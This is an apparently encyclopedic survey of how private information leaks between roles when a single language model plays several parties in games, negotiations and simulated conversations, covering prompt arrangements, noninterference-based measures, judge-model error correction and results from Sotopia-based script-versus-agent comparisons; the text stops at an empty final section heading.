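# Leakage of private information between roles played by one language model

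## What does it mean for one language model to play several roles with secrets?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software around it draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of human writing, including plays, novels and interview transcripts, so one model can write lines for almost any party a user describes, such as a werewolf and a villager in a party game, a buyer and a seller haggling over a chair, or a bystander who overhears a conversation in a language he does not speak. These parties often have things to hide from each other. Real people can keep secrets from each other because they have separate minds, but when one model writes for every party, it is less obvious what keeps their secrets apart. Researchers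 have started to measure how often one party's secret turns up in what another party says or does.

A *role* is a participant in a game, negotiation or scene for whom the model produces speech or actions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model and its sampling software as a simulator, and the characters as simulacra that exist only while the simulator runs. On this view, a role has no memory of its own, so any difference between a villager's lines and a werewolf's has to come from the text the model received or from the model itself.

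### Context and weights

The text that a model receives for one call (one request for output) is its *context*. The *weights* are the numbers that training sets inside the network, billions of them in a large model, and they stay fixed while people use it. *LiveMem* (2026), a paper on models that run for a long time, writes the relation between the two as

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid C_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the next piece of output, $C_t$ the context and $\theta$ the weights. Apart from the luck of the draw, nothing else enters.

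The model conditions on its whole context. If the context includes the sentence "Boris is a werewolf, but Dora does not know this," the second half may well change what the model writes for Dora, but the model still conditions on the first half. One therefore has to test whether the secret leaks into Dora's lines.

Every role a model plays uses the same weights, which hold what the model learned in training. This is a problem for roles that are supposed to lack some of that knowledge. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023) includes a prompt that casts a model as a student who does not know Italian, taking lessons from a teacher. If the model has learned Italian, that knowledge stays in the weights while it plays the student. The cards in a game of Werewolf dealt after training cannot be in the weights, so a secret of this kind can affect what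 a role says only through the context.

In ordinary chat use, nothing else carries over from one call to the next. OpenAI describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history with every request. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software keeps feeding the transcript back in. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier turns still reach the model as input, and OpenAI still bills for them as input. The model can't use text that has dropped out of the context unless, as *LiveMem* points out, some system retrieves it and puts it back.

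Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text can carry over from one role to the next. Anthropic's programming interface returns the reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which Anthropic says developers send back with each later exchange. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's newer models keep earlier blocks in the context by default, while older ones strip them. If a developer has the model speak first as the werewolf and then as the villager in a single conversation, the werewolf's private plans may therefore still be in the context when the model speaks as the villager, and a person reading the transcript would not notice them.

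### Four games and who knows what

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of games and one kind of bargaining.

In **Werewolf** (also known as Mafia), each player gets a secret role card. The werewolves know each other and choose a victim every night. The seer learns one player's role every night, and the villagers know only their own roles. During the day, the surviving players talk and vote one player out. The village wins when no werewolves remain, and the werewolves win when there are as many of them as other players.

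In **Avalon**, a loyal majority plays against an evil minority whose members know who their teammates are. One loyal player, Merlin, also knows who the evil players are. The group votes on teams to send on quests, and team members secretly support or sabotage each quest. Even if the loyal side completes three quests, the evil side can still win by identifying Merlin, so Merlin must steer the others without seeming to know too much.

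In **The Chameleon**, all players see the same list of words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which word is the secret one. Only the chameleon knows who the chameleon is. Each player says one word related to the secret word, and then they all vote on who the chameleon is. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) studies a version in which a chameleon who gets caught can still win by guessing the secret word.

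In a **price negotiation**, the seller has a private lowest price and the buyer has a private highest price, or sometimes just a private target. The item and the asking price are public, and the two trade offers until they agree or one of them walks away.

### Three ways to set up the same game

How the developer arranges the calls to the model determines what a role's lines can depend on more than the game does. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) built three arrangements inside one simulation framework and printed the prompt for each. Their example is two strangers at a party, Donovan and Benjamin, who want to find out whether they have a friend in common.

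In the *script arrangement*, the model receives every role's secrets and writes the whole interaction in one call. The prompt contains a list of both men's friends and an instruction to write a script of at most 20 turns.

In the *full-view arrangement*, the model speaks as one role at a time, but its context contains facts that role cannot know. For example, the model has to speak as Donovan, but the prompt also includes Benjamin's goal and list of friends. Developers end up with this arrangement even when they aren't testing anything. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes how games and simulations keep a record of the scene (who is present, who can hear whom, which languages each character speaks) and pass it to a model, which then speaks as one character.

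With *separate contexts*, the same weights produce every role, but each role has its own context containing only that role's information. Donovan's prompt now gives Benjamin's goal as "Unknown". *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) set up Werewolf this way, with one OpenAI model playing all seven players. Each player's prompt contained the rules, that player's card, the 15 latest messages, a selection of older ones, a summary of the game from that player's point of view, advice from past games and an instruction to reason step by step.

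A small game of Werewolf shows the difference. Anna and Boris are the werewolves, Chen is the seer, and Dora, Emil, Farid and Greta are villagers. During the first night, the werewolves killed Greta, and Chen learned that Boris is a werewolf. It is now morning, Chen has not spoken yet, and the model has to write a line for Dora.

| In the context when Dora speaks | Script | Full view | Separate contexts |
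|---|---|---|---|
| The rules, Greta's death, the morning's talk so far | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dora's own card | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cards of the other five survivors | Yes | Yes | No |
| The night talk in which Anna and Boris chose Greta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chen's discovery about Boris | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the call returns | Everybody's lines | Dora's next line | Dora's next line |

The first two columns hold the same secrets, but the model has to do different things with them. In the third, there is no text about Boris's card. If Dora accuses Boris there, the accusation came from the public talk, luck, or something in the shared weights. For example, the model might write in a recognizable way whenever it plays a liar. This last explanation is speculative but reasonable to consider, since Karabag and colleagues remark that copies of one model have the same knowledge and reasoning,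 which they liken to players who agreed on a strategy beforehand.

Most studies of games and negotiations give each role a separate context. Their win rates and detection rates measure how well a role hides its secret in public and how well the other roles infer it. They don't measure how secrets flow between roles inside one context.

Studies' labels for their setups are not fully reliable guides to what each context contained. The example prompt that Zhou and colleagues print for separate contexts withholds Benjamin's goal but still lists, under "secrets", that he descends from an oil tycoon and has rejected the family fortune. The same group had to read the source code of *Generative Agents*, a 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues, to learn how it produced its characters' conversations, and found that the initial version used something close to the script arrangement. In the Werewolf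 study, the advice from past games came from a pool of all players' private summaries and public replies, including those of the werewolves. Private text from one role therefore ended up in another role's prompt. This seems harmless, since Xu and colleagues assigned roles at random for each game in the pool, so a player's old role gives no clue to the new one.

### Why one model plays everybody

Cost is one reason to have the model write the whole conversation as a script. A 20-turn script takes one call, whereas separate contexts for each role need a call for every turn, and by default each call resends the conversation so far.

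The other reasons depend on how the dialogues will be used. Social scientists and designers want simulated people to study. Chatbot developers want more training conversations than human volunteers will supply. In *LLM Roleplay* (2024), for example, a model plays a human user with a persona and a goal, and a small function sends the chatbot only the words the model put in double quotes, so the rest of its output stays on the user's side. Games have a clear winner and a known secret, which makes them convenient tests of bluffing and inference. A model that plays all sides can also produce as many matches as the researcher will pay for. Xu and colleagues collected up to 40 games of Werewolf through such self-play for the players to draw advice from.

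### Leakage, self-disclosure and deduction

Only some of the ways a secret can come out in a game are failures to keep the roles apart. To tell which, it helps to look at each role's *information set*, which is what the role is entitled to know at a given moment. Dora's consists of the rules, her own card, Greta's death and whatever anyone has said aloud that morning.

*Cross-role leakage* happens when one role's speech or choices depend on another role's secret that it had no permitted way to learn. For example, Dora says, "Boris is a werewolf, Chen checked him last night." Chen has kept quiet, so nothing in Dora's information set supports her claim. Zhang gives a real case in which two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. A character who knows no Spanish is asked what they said and answers that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse. The same answer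 would not be leakage if the character had a working translator.

*Self-disclosure* happens when a role gives away its own secret in public, as when Anna says, "Boris and I picked Greta because she never talks." Anna was entitled to know everything in that sentence, and the same blunder could happen with seven separate contexts or seven people. In The Chameleon, self-disclosure tends to be subtler, such as a clue word that is too close to the secret one. Karabag and colleagues conclude that language models playing that game reveal too much in this way.

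The games are meant to be played by *deduction* from public speech. For example, Dora says, "Boris has defended Anna three times this morning and nobody had accused her, so I think they are together." Her conclusion is true and concerns a secret, but she based it entirely on what was said at the table. A chameleon who works out the secret word from the others' clues is also using deduction.

Which information is private changes as the game goes on. Once Anna has blurted out her line, her card is in everyone's information set and Dora may repeat it. The same applies to what Chen found if he decides to announce it. Actions can also leak information, even when nothing a role says seems odd. If Dora says something bland about Boris and then votes against him because his card is in the context, her vote is a leak. A buyer's opening offer is also a leak if it exactly matches the seller's secret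 minimum because that number was in the context.

The buyer may instead have been lucky. Two of the five other survivors in Dora's game are werewolves, so a villager who accuses one of them at random is right 40% of the time. A single correct accusation is therefore weak evidence of leakage. To detect leakage, one has to compare what Dora says and how she votes across games that differ only in who holds the werewolf cards.

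## How is leakage between roles measured?

In game theory, a player can act only on their information state, which *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines as the record of everything that player has observed and done so far. Here, this is the same as an information set. A strategy assigns an action to each information state, or a probability to each action if the player randomizes. So if two games look identical to Dora, she has to behave the same way in both, even if the cards she can't see are different.

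Let $I$ be a role's information set, and let $s$ and $s'$ be any two secrets that it cannot tell apart. The role keeps the boundary if

$$P(a \mid I, s) = P(a \mid I, s')$$

for every action $a$, which may be a vote, an offer or a line of speech. For example, suppose Dora has heard exactly the same talk in two games, but Anna's fellow werewolf is Boris in one and Emil in the other. If Dora votes for Boris 60% of the time in the first game and 20% in the second, the cards have influenced her vote.

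Security researchers call this kind of condition *noninterference*, meaning that changing a protected input must not change what an outsider can observe. *AgentSecBench* (2026) adapts it to agents built on language models and makes exceptions for information flows that the rules permit. The probabilistic version requires equal probabilities instead of identical outputs, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies it to conversations with models. In the formula above, permitted flows don't count as leakage because $I$ is held fixed. For example, what Boris says at the table may depend on his card, and Dora may react to what he says.

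Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, use the same condition to check whether irrelevant details, such as the order of a list of tools, change the results of security tests. They point out that it takes two runs to show a violation. If the model's output is random, it takes many runs of each setup, and counting how often runs from the two setups disagree isn't enough. In their example, an attack succeeds 50% of the time in one setup and 60% in the other. Runs from different setups then disagree half the time, but so do two runs from the first setup. One has to compare the success rates instead, and finding no difference for the secrets tested doesn't show that there is none for other secrets.

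With separate contexts, a single call meets the condition automatically because the model gets the same input in both games. In the full-view arrangement, the tester can keep the scene fixed and edit only the secret. Scripts are harder to test because the model also writes the public talk, which may change with the secret. The tester would have to stop the script just before Dora's line, change the card and have the model continue from the same text.

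### Searching for the secret

Most measures are cruder than this, and the simplest is to search the output for the secret. In *PRISM*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) study passwords and keys that pass along a chain of cooperating agents, and they count a leak when the final output contains the secret as an exact string. *AgentLeak* (2026) plants unique markers in private data for the same purpose. This works well for a random string, which wouldn't appear by chance, but any villager might deduce or guess that "Boris is a werewolf" and say so without a leak. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) scores separately whether a fact came out and whether the recipient was entitled to it, and a search can measure only the first.

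Exact matching also misses paraphrases. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), annotators labeled 200 outputs and found that 100 disclosed something sensitive, including 12 that exact matching had missed.

A guessing test can detect leaks subtler than a paraphrase. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story. A second model then read two stories and guessed which one went with a given word. For one writer model, it was right 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. One story written with "violin" as the secret describes a slender stringed instrument and its bow. When the researchers told the models to avoid everything associated with the word, accuracy fell well below 50% for most of them, because they avoided the word so thoroughly that the guesser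 picked the other story. This is self-disclosure, since the models were giving away their own secret, but a role could also leak another role's secret by avoiding it, for example if Dora never suspects Boris because his card is in the context.

To catch paraphrases, researchers give the text and the secret to a second model, called a judge, and ask whether the text reveals the secret. The judge in *Facts Without Rules* (2026) sorts outputs into exact disclosure, paraphrase, inference about the category and no disclosure. It caught roughly 95% to 98% of the leaks in an audited setting, and over 97% of its flags were correct. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a judge's answers matched those of human annotators on 92% of 50 tasks.

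That sounds good enough, but small errors matter a lot when leaks are rare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the rate that an imperfect judge will report:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Here $\theta$ is the true rate, $q_1$ the share of real leaks that the judge catches and $q_0$ the share of clean texts that it passes. The judge in *AgentLeak* misses 7.4% of leaks and raises a false alarm on fewer than 5% of clean texts. Taking the full 5%, a true leak rate of 2% would show up as 6.8%, and most of the reported leaks would be false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reverses the formula to recover the true rate:

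$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$, which must come from human-labeled texts similar to those under study.

Even a perfect judge reads one game at a time, so it can't tell whether an unexplained accusation came from Boris's card or whether Dora deduced or guessed it.

### Twin scenes and net use

Zhang gets around this by writing every scene twice. In one scene, Alex says out of Mira's hearing that the glove is in the church. In its twin, he says that the broom is in the stairwell. Everything else is the same, and a companion asks Mira what she knows about the item. A reply uses the *target* if it names the object or place from its own scene, and the *foil* if it names one from the twin. *Net use* is

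$$D = I(\text{target}) - I(\text{foil})$$

where each $I$ is 1 if the reply names such a fact and 0 if it doesn't. Zhang averages $D$ over the replies and reports it in percentage points. It reaches 100 if every reply names its own scene's fact and none names the twin's.

Suppose the model likes churches and has Mira guess "the church" in 10% of replies, whatever Alex said. Those replies add 10 points in the first scene, where the church is the target, and subtract 10 in the second, where it is the foil. To see why this works in general, call the scenes $A$ and $B$ and their facts $a$ and $b$, and write $P_A(b)$ for the chance that a reply in scene $A$ names fact $b$. The average over the pair is

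$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_A(a) - P_B(a)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_B(b) - P_A(b)\big]$$

Each bracket compares how often the same fact comes up under two different secrets. Both brackets are zero for a role that keeps the boundary, even if churches are easier to guess than stairwells. If net use differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the role has broken the boundary. A net use of zero is weaker evidence that the role kept it, because the secret may have affected something the scorer doesn't count, such as Mira's tone. Net use also can't show which of Mira's replies leaked, since a lucky guess and a leak look the same in a single reply.

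The scorer is a set of rules that looks for 12 objects, 12 places and their synonyms. For 773 of 782 replies, it agreed with human labels on whether the reply used the target. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, only 0.3% of replies named the target, so the characters' knowledge came from the speech.

### Choices

Researchers can test whether private information leaks into a role's actions by giving the role a short list of options, changing only the hidden fact and checking whether its choices shift. Zhang had characters choose between two places to search. Moving the hidden object from place B to place A, in speech or events the character couldn't follow, raised the share who chose A by 49 to 63 percentage points, depending on why the character lacked access. Of the practical measures, this one comes closest to the formal definition, because with only two options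 researchers can estimate the role's whole distribution of actions.

*Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) applies the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players, here Alice and Bob, each decide whether to cooperate or betray the other. The experimenters privately told Alice always to cooperate or always to betray Bob, and used paired examples to test whether Bob's behavior changed. To save computing time, their software reused the model's internal encoding of Alice's messages, which the model had computed with her private instructions in its context. Those instructions could therefore affect Bob even though they weren't in the text he received.

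For a script about two strangers looking for a shared friend, one can also record how early the friend's name first comes up.

### Silence and hints

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything has a net use of zero. Zhang therefore also measures *permitted use*, the share of replies that use the fact when the role is allowed to know it. The scene stays the same except that the role can now learn the fact; for example, Mira can hear Alex. When one model had to filter the scene for its character before replying, it reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even for a character who understood Japanese, and its permitted use fell from 86% to zero. Its low leakage in that test is weak evidence that it can keep roles apart.

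A yes-or-no count of leaks works badly for partial hints. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), a judge and a human reviewer agreed on 93 of 100 conversations. In the other seven, the assistant had revealed part of a secret or a strong hint, which the judge sometimes flagged even though the rule counted only complete disclosures.

Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SNEAK*, give hints a graded score instead. In their version of The Chameleon, a model writes a short clue to a secret word, and a guesser who doesn't know the word assigns a probability to each candidate. Leakage is

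$$L = \frac{p - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the guesser gives to the secret word and $n$ is the number of candidates. The score is 0 at chance, which is also the floor, and 1 when the guesser is certain. With 12 words, a guesser who puts 25% on the right one gives a leakage of 0.18. A second score, utility, measures whether an ally who knows the word can pick out the clue from among decoys. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest leakage of the models in the main comparison, about 12 on a scale of 100, but its utility was only 15, so its clues told the ally very little as well. Human players had a leakage of 34 and a utility of 91. These scores are about self-disclosure, but a low leakage score needs the same kind of check when the secret belongs to another role.

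### A worked vote

In this example, which uses invented numbers, all seven players from the earlier game of Werewolf survive the first night. Dora, a villager, can vote against six others, two of whom are werewolves, so a random vote picks a werewolf 33% of the time. With separate contexts, she picks one 45% of the time, because she can learn something from the public talk. In the full-view arrangement, with all the cards in her context, she picks one 80% of the time.

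The leak is 80 − 45 = 35 points. Subtracting the random rate instead would give 47, but 12 of those points are deduction.

The 35-point difference is meaningful only if Dora hears the same talk in both arrangements. If each game runs freely, the other players in the full-view games may speak differently because they know the cards, and Dora could pick up legitimate clues from them. It is safer to freeze the transcript just before the vote and ask for her vote with and without the cards in the prompt. The two prompts still differ in length and layout, so a careful tester would also swap the cards inside the full-view prompt and check whether her vote changes with them. With 100 independent votes in each arrangement, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 12 points either way.

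### From one turn to a whole game

One leak can spoil a game, so even a low rate per turn may be a problem. If every turn leaks with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in $n$ turns is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each turn independently has a 2% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak over 30 turns is about 45%. Tapwal and colleagues use a more general formula in which each agent in the chain has its own probability of leaking.

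Real leaks are unlikely to be independent. Tapwal and colleagues note that once an agent repeats a secret, it enters the shared text and later agents become more likely to repeat it. They therefore consider the assumption of independence conservative. This is true for the number of leaks, but repetitions after the first leak don't affect the chance of at least one leak. In a game, later repetitions may not count as leakage, since the secret is already public.

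Leaks can also cluster in certain games. Zhang found that a change in prompt layout alone could take a model from no net use to over 60 points. Suppose that one game in 20 has a prompt that makes the model leak on 40% of turns, and the other 19 never leak. The model then leaks on an average of 2% of turns, but only 5% of games contain a leak. Counting the games with at least one leak is therefore better than estimating their number from the average.

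### Software errors and leading questions

The software running a test can leak a role's private output even when the role didn't disclose it. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, traced most of the leaks in their runs to code that published private output when a model left out its answer tags. Errors can also hide leaks, since an empty reply contains no secret. Bounite and Iklassov found that a security benchmark reported a 0% success rate for attacks when the server had rejected every request. In Zhang's study, Anthropic's content filter withheld 65 of 3,936 replies from Claude Opus 5.5. Zhang counted those 65 as not using the secret, and excluding them changed none of the main estimates by more than 0.1 points.

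Measured leakage also depends on the question asked. When a companion asked Zhang's characters what the speakers had said in a language the characters didn't know, net use averaged 81.7 points across 11 models. It averaged 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next. A rate measured with the first question would be much too high to use as the 2% in the formula above, since few turns in an ordinary game ask a role for the secret outright.

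## What happens when one model writes every side of a conversation?

When one model writes the whole conversation as a script, only its own handling of the text keeps the roles' knowledge separate. Zhou and colleagues seem to have been the first to compare scripts directly with conversations between separate agents. Their experiment is partly dated because it used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, two models from 2023. It is still the main evidence on scripts, because later work has repeated only parts of it.

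### The comparison

The experiment uses Sotopia, a set of 90 social scenarios and 40 characters for testing how well models handle social situations. Each scenario has a public part, such as somebody selling an antique chair for $100 on a patio, and a private goal for each character, such as buying the chair for $80. Each character also has a profile with a job, a personality and a secret (one character pays for a student's education). Characters can speak, gesture, act or leave.

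Zhou and colleagues call the script arrangement SCRIPT mode, the full-view arrangement MINDREADERS mode and separate contexts AGENTS mode. They ran 450 conversations for each model in each mode, with five pairs of characters in every scenario. GPT-4 then scored how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10.

| Average goal score | Separate contexts (AGENTS) | Full view (MINDREADERS) | Script (SCRIPT) |
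|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

For both models, scripts scored highest and separate contexts lowest. With Mixtral, showing each character the other's private information (middle column) closed almost 90% of the gap between separate contexts and scripts. With GPT-3.5, it closed only about a third, so most of the scripts' advantage came from something other than access to that information.

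Goal scores alone can't show leakage. Sotopia also scores secret-keeping from −10 to 0, but the averages were between −0.05 and −0.20 in all three modes. Scripts had the worst average for GPT-3.5 and the best for Mixtral. This score measures self-disclosure, so a script could easily score well even if Donovan knows who Benjamin's friends are without being told. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked at two tasks more closely.

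### The mutual friend

The first task is to find a mutual friend at a party. In the printed example, Donovan and Benjamin each know five friends' hobbies and employers, and only Jacob is on both lists. The instructions forbid the men from just listing names. In the script, Donovan asks what brings Benjamin to the party, and in his next line he asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob, although nothing Benjamin said pointed to Jacob. But a man who picked one of his five friends at random would start with Jacob 20% of the time, so a single script doesn't prove much.

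Zhou and colleagues measured how far into each conversation the mutual friend's name first came up, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The average was 0.13 in scripts and 0.39 in conversations between separate agents. In a 20-turn conversation, that is roughly the third turn compared with the eighth.

The difference is large, but the measure is indirect. The relative position of the mutual friend's name depends partly on how long the men keep talking after they find their friend. Separate agents can also reach the name early by breaking the rules, as when Benjamin asks about all five of his friends in one sentence. That would make the gap look smaller than it is. A more direct measure would be how often the first friend Donovan names is the mutual one, which should be 20% of the time if he is guessing. An even better test would be to edit Benjamin's list so that the mutual friend is Chris,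 leave Donovan's list alone, and see whether Donovan now asks about Chris.

The name also came up early in MINDREADERS conversations, as it did in the scripts. So having the model speak as one man at a time didn't help as long as both lists were in the context.

The script prompt calls for a script "between two characters based on their social goals" but contains no instruction to keep the men ignorant of each other's friends. Only the scenario implies their ignorance, since two men who already knew would have nothing to find out. The MINDREADERS prompt addresses the model as Donovan and gives him Benjamin's list, so the list is arguably part of what Donovan knows and may use. The experiment therefore shows what these models did when nobody asked them to keep the roles' knowledge apart, but not whether they could have done so.

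### Why so many scripts end in a deal

In the second task, a buyer and a seller, each with a private target price, bargain over an item. GPT-4 judged that the two had agreed on a sale in 94% of scripts, but in only 30% of conversations between separate agents.

The evidence suggests that this result more likely comes from the model's tendency to write happy endings than from leakage. Leakage could also produce it, because a model that has access to both targets can have the seller offer exactly what the buyer will pay.

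MINDREADERS agents also knew both targets. In the friend task, they achieved their goals about as well as scripts did, as one would expect if agents without this knowledge did worse only because they lacked it. In bargaining, they scored significantly worse than scripts, so knowing the other side's price was not enough to match the scripts' results. This comparison uses goal scores, not deals, so it is only indirect evidence about the 94%.

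The prompts also differ in how they present leaving, which probably affects the deal rate. The AGENTS and MINDREADERS prompts include a note that the character can leave if he finds the conversation uninteresting or loses patience. The script prompt lists leaving as an available action but gives no reasons for it. Zhou and colleagues observed that separate agents tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely, whereas the characters in scripts always ended up agreeing. Walking away can be the right decision when a buyer won't pay what the seller needs, so a deal rate of 94% isn't obviously better than one of 30%.

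In the summary on their project page, Zhou and colleagues report leakage in scripts of cooperative scenarios and excessive agreeableness in scripts of competitive ones. Leakage may also have occurred in the bargaining scripts. Counting deals can't reveal it, but changing only the seller's private price could.

### Training agents on scripts

The strongest evidence for agreeableness comes from another experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues tested whether separate agents could learn from scripts. They wrote 269 new scenarios and had GPT-3.5 produce scripts for them, which yielded 1,252 usable conversations. They then split each script into single turns and trained GPT-3.5 to produce the speaker's next line from the scenario, the speaker's own goal and the conversation so far. The training examples left out the other character's goal, as separate contexts would.

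After this training, separate agents reached a deal in 93% of bargaining conversations, up from 30%. They couldn't see each other's targets, so a deal rate like the script's doesn't require leakage. The agents had probably just learned to agree.

The average goal score over all scenarios rose from 6.95 to 7.93, about two thirds of the way to the script's 8.44. But according to Zhou and colleagues, the agents barely improved in cooperative scenarios, where success depends on finding out what the other person knows. (A table in their appendix gives the trained agents 9.78 for the friend task and 2.73 for bargaining, which is the opposite of what the text describes. The entries may be in the wrong places.)

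This failure comes from how the training examples were built. When Donovan asks about Jacob in a script, he is right because the model writing both roles has seen both lists. The training example leaves out Benjamin's list, so Donovan seems to name the right friend early by luck. The model learned to name a friend early too, but without the list that made the guess right. In one conversation after training, Donovan asks about Chris, Benjamin doesn't know anybody who fits the description, and Donovan moves on to Demetrius. Going through five friends in random order takes three tries on average to reach the right one.

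Leakage in a script can therefore cause problems for an agent that never sees anybody else's secrets. It is also hard to notice when checking the data, because scripts read well. Graduate students who compared pairs of conversations found scripts substantially more natural than the wordy exchanges between separate agents. After training, the agents' lines were much shorter, and the difference in naturalness was no longer statistically significant.

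Some developers now avoid scripts when they generate conversations. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes a prompt for setting up a simulated support call in which one model plays the customer and another plays the agent. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not script the full dialogue in one pass".

### Repetitions with newer models

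No one seems to have published a repeat of the full comparison with models released in 2025 or 2026. *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of talking video avatars, comes closest. It compares a script mode with an agent mode on Sotopia's 90 scenarios, but its dialogue comes from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024.

Scripts again scored higher on goals, with 8.87 against 6.54 for separate agents. They scored lower on keeping secrets, with −2.33 against −1.77, and Shangguan and colleagues conclude that full access leads to inadvertent leakage. They also had 22 people rate a sample of the dialogues from 1 to 5 on how well the characters kept their secrets, but these raters scored scripts slightly higher, at 3.49 against 3.41 for agents.

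The study also gives an example that looks like cross-role leakage. An employee named Kai tells Chen only that he has "a personal situation", and Chen replies, "Family comes first." Chen may have got the family detail from Kai's private profile, but family is also an obvious guess when someone mentions a personal situation. Repeating the scene with a court case as Kai's private problem would show which it was.

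It also isn't entirely clear which arrangement this study tested. Shangguan and colleagues describe script mode as a dialogue agent that receives both characters' profiles and goals, which would fit either a script or the full-view arrangement. Zhou and colleagues had recommended that papers report what information each simulated character receives, and had proposed a standard card for this.

*Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) tests a related question with more recent models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini. A single agent that had all the information about a structure built nearly all of it. When the builder had to rely on other agents for directions, average progress over 20 turns was only 10% to 16% beyond the starting point. No model wrote every side of the conversation, so the experiment doesn't measure leakage. But it suggests that results from one fully informed model still overstate what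 several models can do when they have to talk to each other.

### When can one context stand in for several?

A script saves money, as does any other way of replacing several conversations with one. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) formally describes when this replacement leaves the output unchanged for teams of agents that share the same weights but have different instructions, such as a programmer and a reviewer.

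Let $b$ be the model, $p_i$ the prompt for role $i$, and $h_{t-1}$ the history before turn $t$. If role $i_t$ speaks next, its message is drawn from

$$m_t \sim b(\cdot \mid p_{i_t}, h_{t-1})$$

The paper compares a team of separate agents with a single agent that keeps one history and puts in the speaking role's prompt before every turn. Its Proposition 1 states that both produce the same distribution of transcripts under three conditions:

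1. Tools give the same result whenever they receive the same input.
2. The choice of who speaks next depends only on the visible history and the tools' results.
3. The model's choice of words is deterministic, or both systems use the same random numbers.

The proof is by induction on turns. Both systems draw the first message from the same distribution, so their histories after one turn have the same distribution, and the same argument applies to every later turn. The third condition is stricter than necessary, since independent draws from the same distribution would also give the same distribution of transcripts.

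None of the three conditions mentions private information, and a game with secrets can satisfy all of them. One example is the daytime discussion in Werewolf, if players speak in a fixed order and use no tools. Boris's card can be part of his prompt, which the single agent removes before it speaks as Dora. A secret that is fixed from the start therefore doesn't break the proposition. However, this "single agent" is really the arrangement with separate contexts, because every call still contains only one role's secrets.

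The night is more difficult. The game software has to call on the seer, and nobody can tell from the public history who that is, so the second condition fails. Chen then learns that Boris is a werewolf, which has to be in Chen's context the next morning but not in Dora's. The proposition doesn't allow for this, because it gives each role a fixed prompt and one history that everybody shares. The proof would still work if each role had a private history, but there would no longer be a single conversation.

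Li (2026) states this restriction explicitly in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*. According to Li, a single agent can faithfully replace several only if they use the same model, can take turns without losing information, and base their outputs on a shared history "with no private state". Li lists agents with private information and debates between opponents among the systems that a single agent can't replace. For teams that meet these conditions, Li had GPT-4o-mini do the work of three or four cooperating agents in one call, in effect writing a script. Accuracy on three sets of problems changed by between −2 and +4 percentage points, and token use fell by 54% on average.

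### The cheap version keeps the old prompts

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* describes software that works differently from the system in its proof. The software uses the full-view arrangement. Before each turn, it adds the new role's prompt to the end of the conversation and keeps everything that came before. If Boris has already spoken, his prompt, including his werewolf card, is still in the context when the model speaks as Dora.

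In the proof, Dora's line has the distribution $b(\cdot \mid p_D, h)$, where $h$ contains only the public talk. In the software, it has the distribution $b(\cdot \mid h, p_B, p_D)$, leaving aside the exact order. The software's distribution can depend on Boris's card, which is in $p_B$, while the proof's can't.

Even for cooperating agents, then, the proof doesn't guarantee that the software will behave like the original team. In a test on programming problems with Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, one automatically designed team solved 86.8% of problems with separate calls and 90.5% as a single conversation, which used about 40% more input tokens. The paper attributes a small improvement in another test to extra context. All of its tests involve cooperating roles, such as a programmer and a reviewer, for which more context is welcome. If the roles have secrets, a leak would come from that extra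 context.

Unfortunately, the savings depend on this design. A model's encoding of each token depends on the text before it, so the software can store and reuse encodings only as long as that earlier text stays the same. If a new prompt replaced the one at the beginning, the model would have to encode all the text after it again. Adding the new prompt at the end avoids this. By the paper's formula, the savings are zero when the roles' contexts share no text.

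A model that writes every role in a single context could in principle see Boris's private card and still write Dora's lines exactly as if it had not. Whether it does depends on the model and can't be proved from the arrangement of calls alone.

### Going from separate calls to a script

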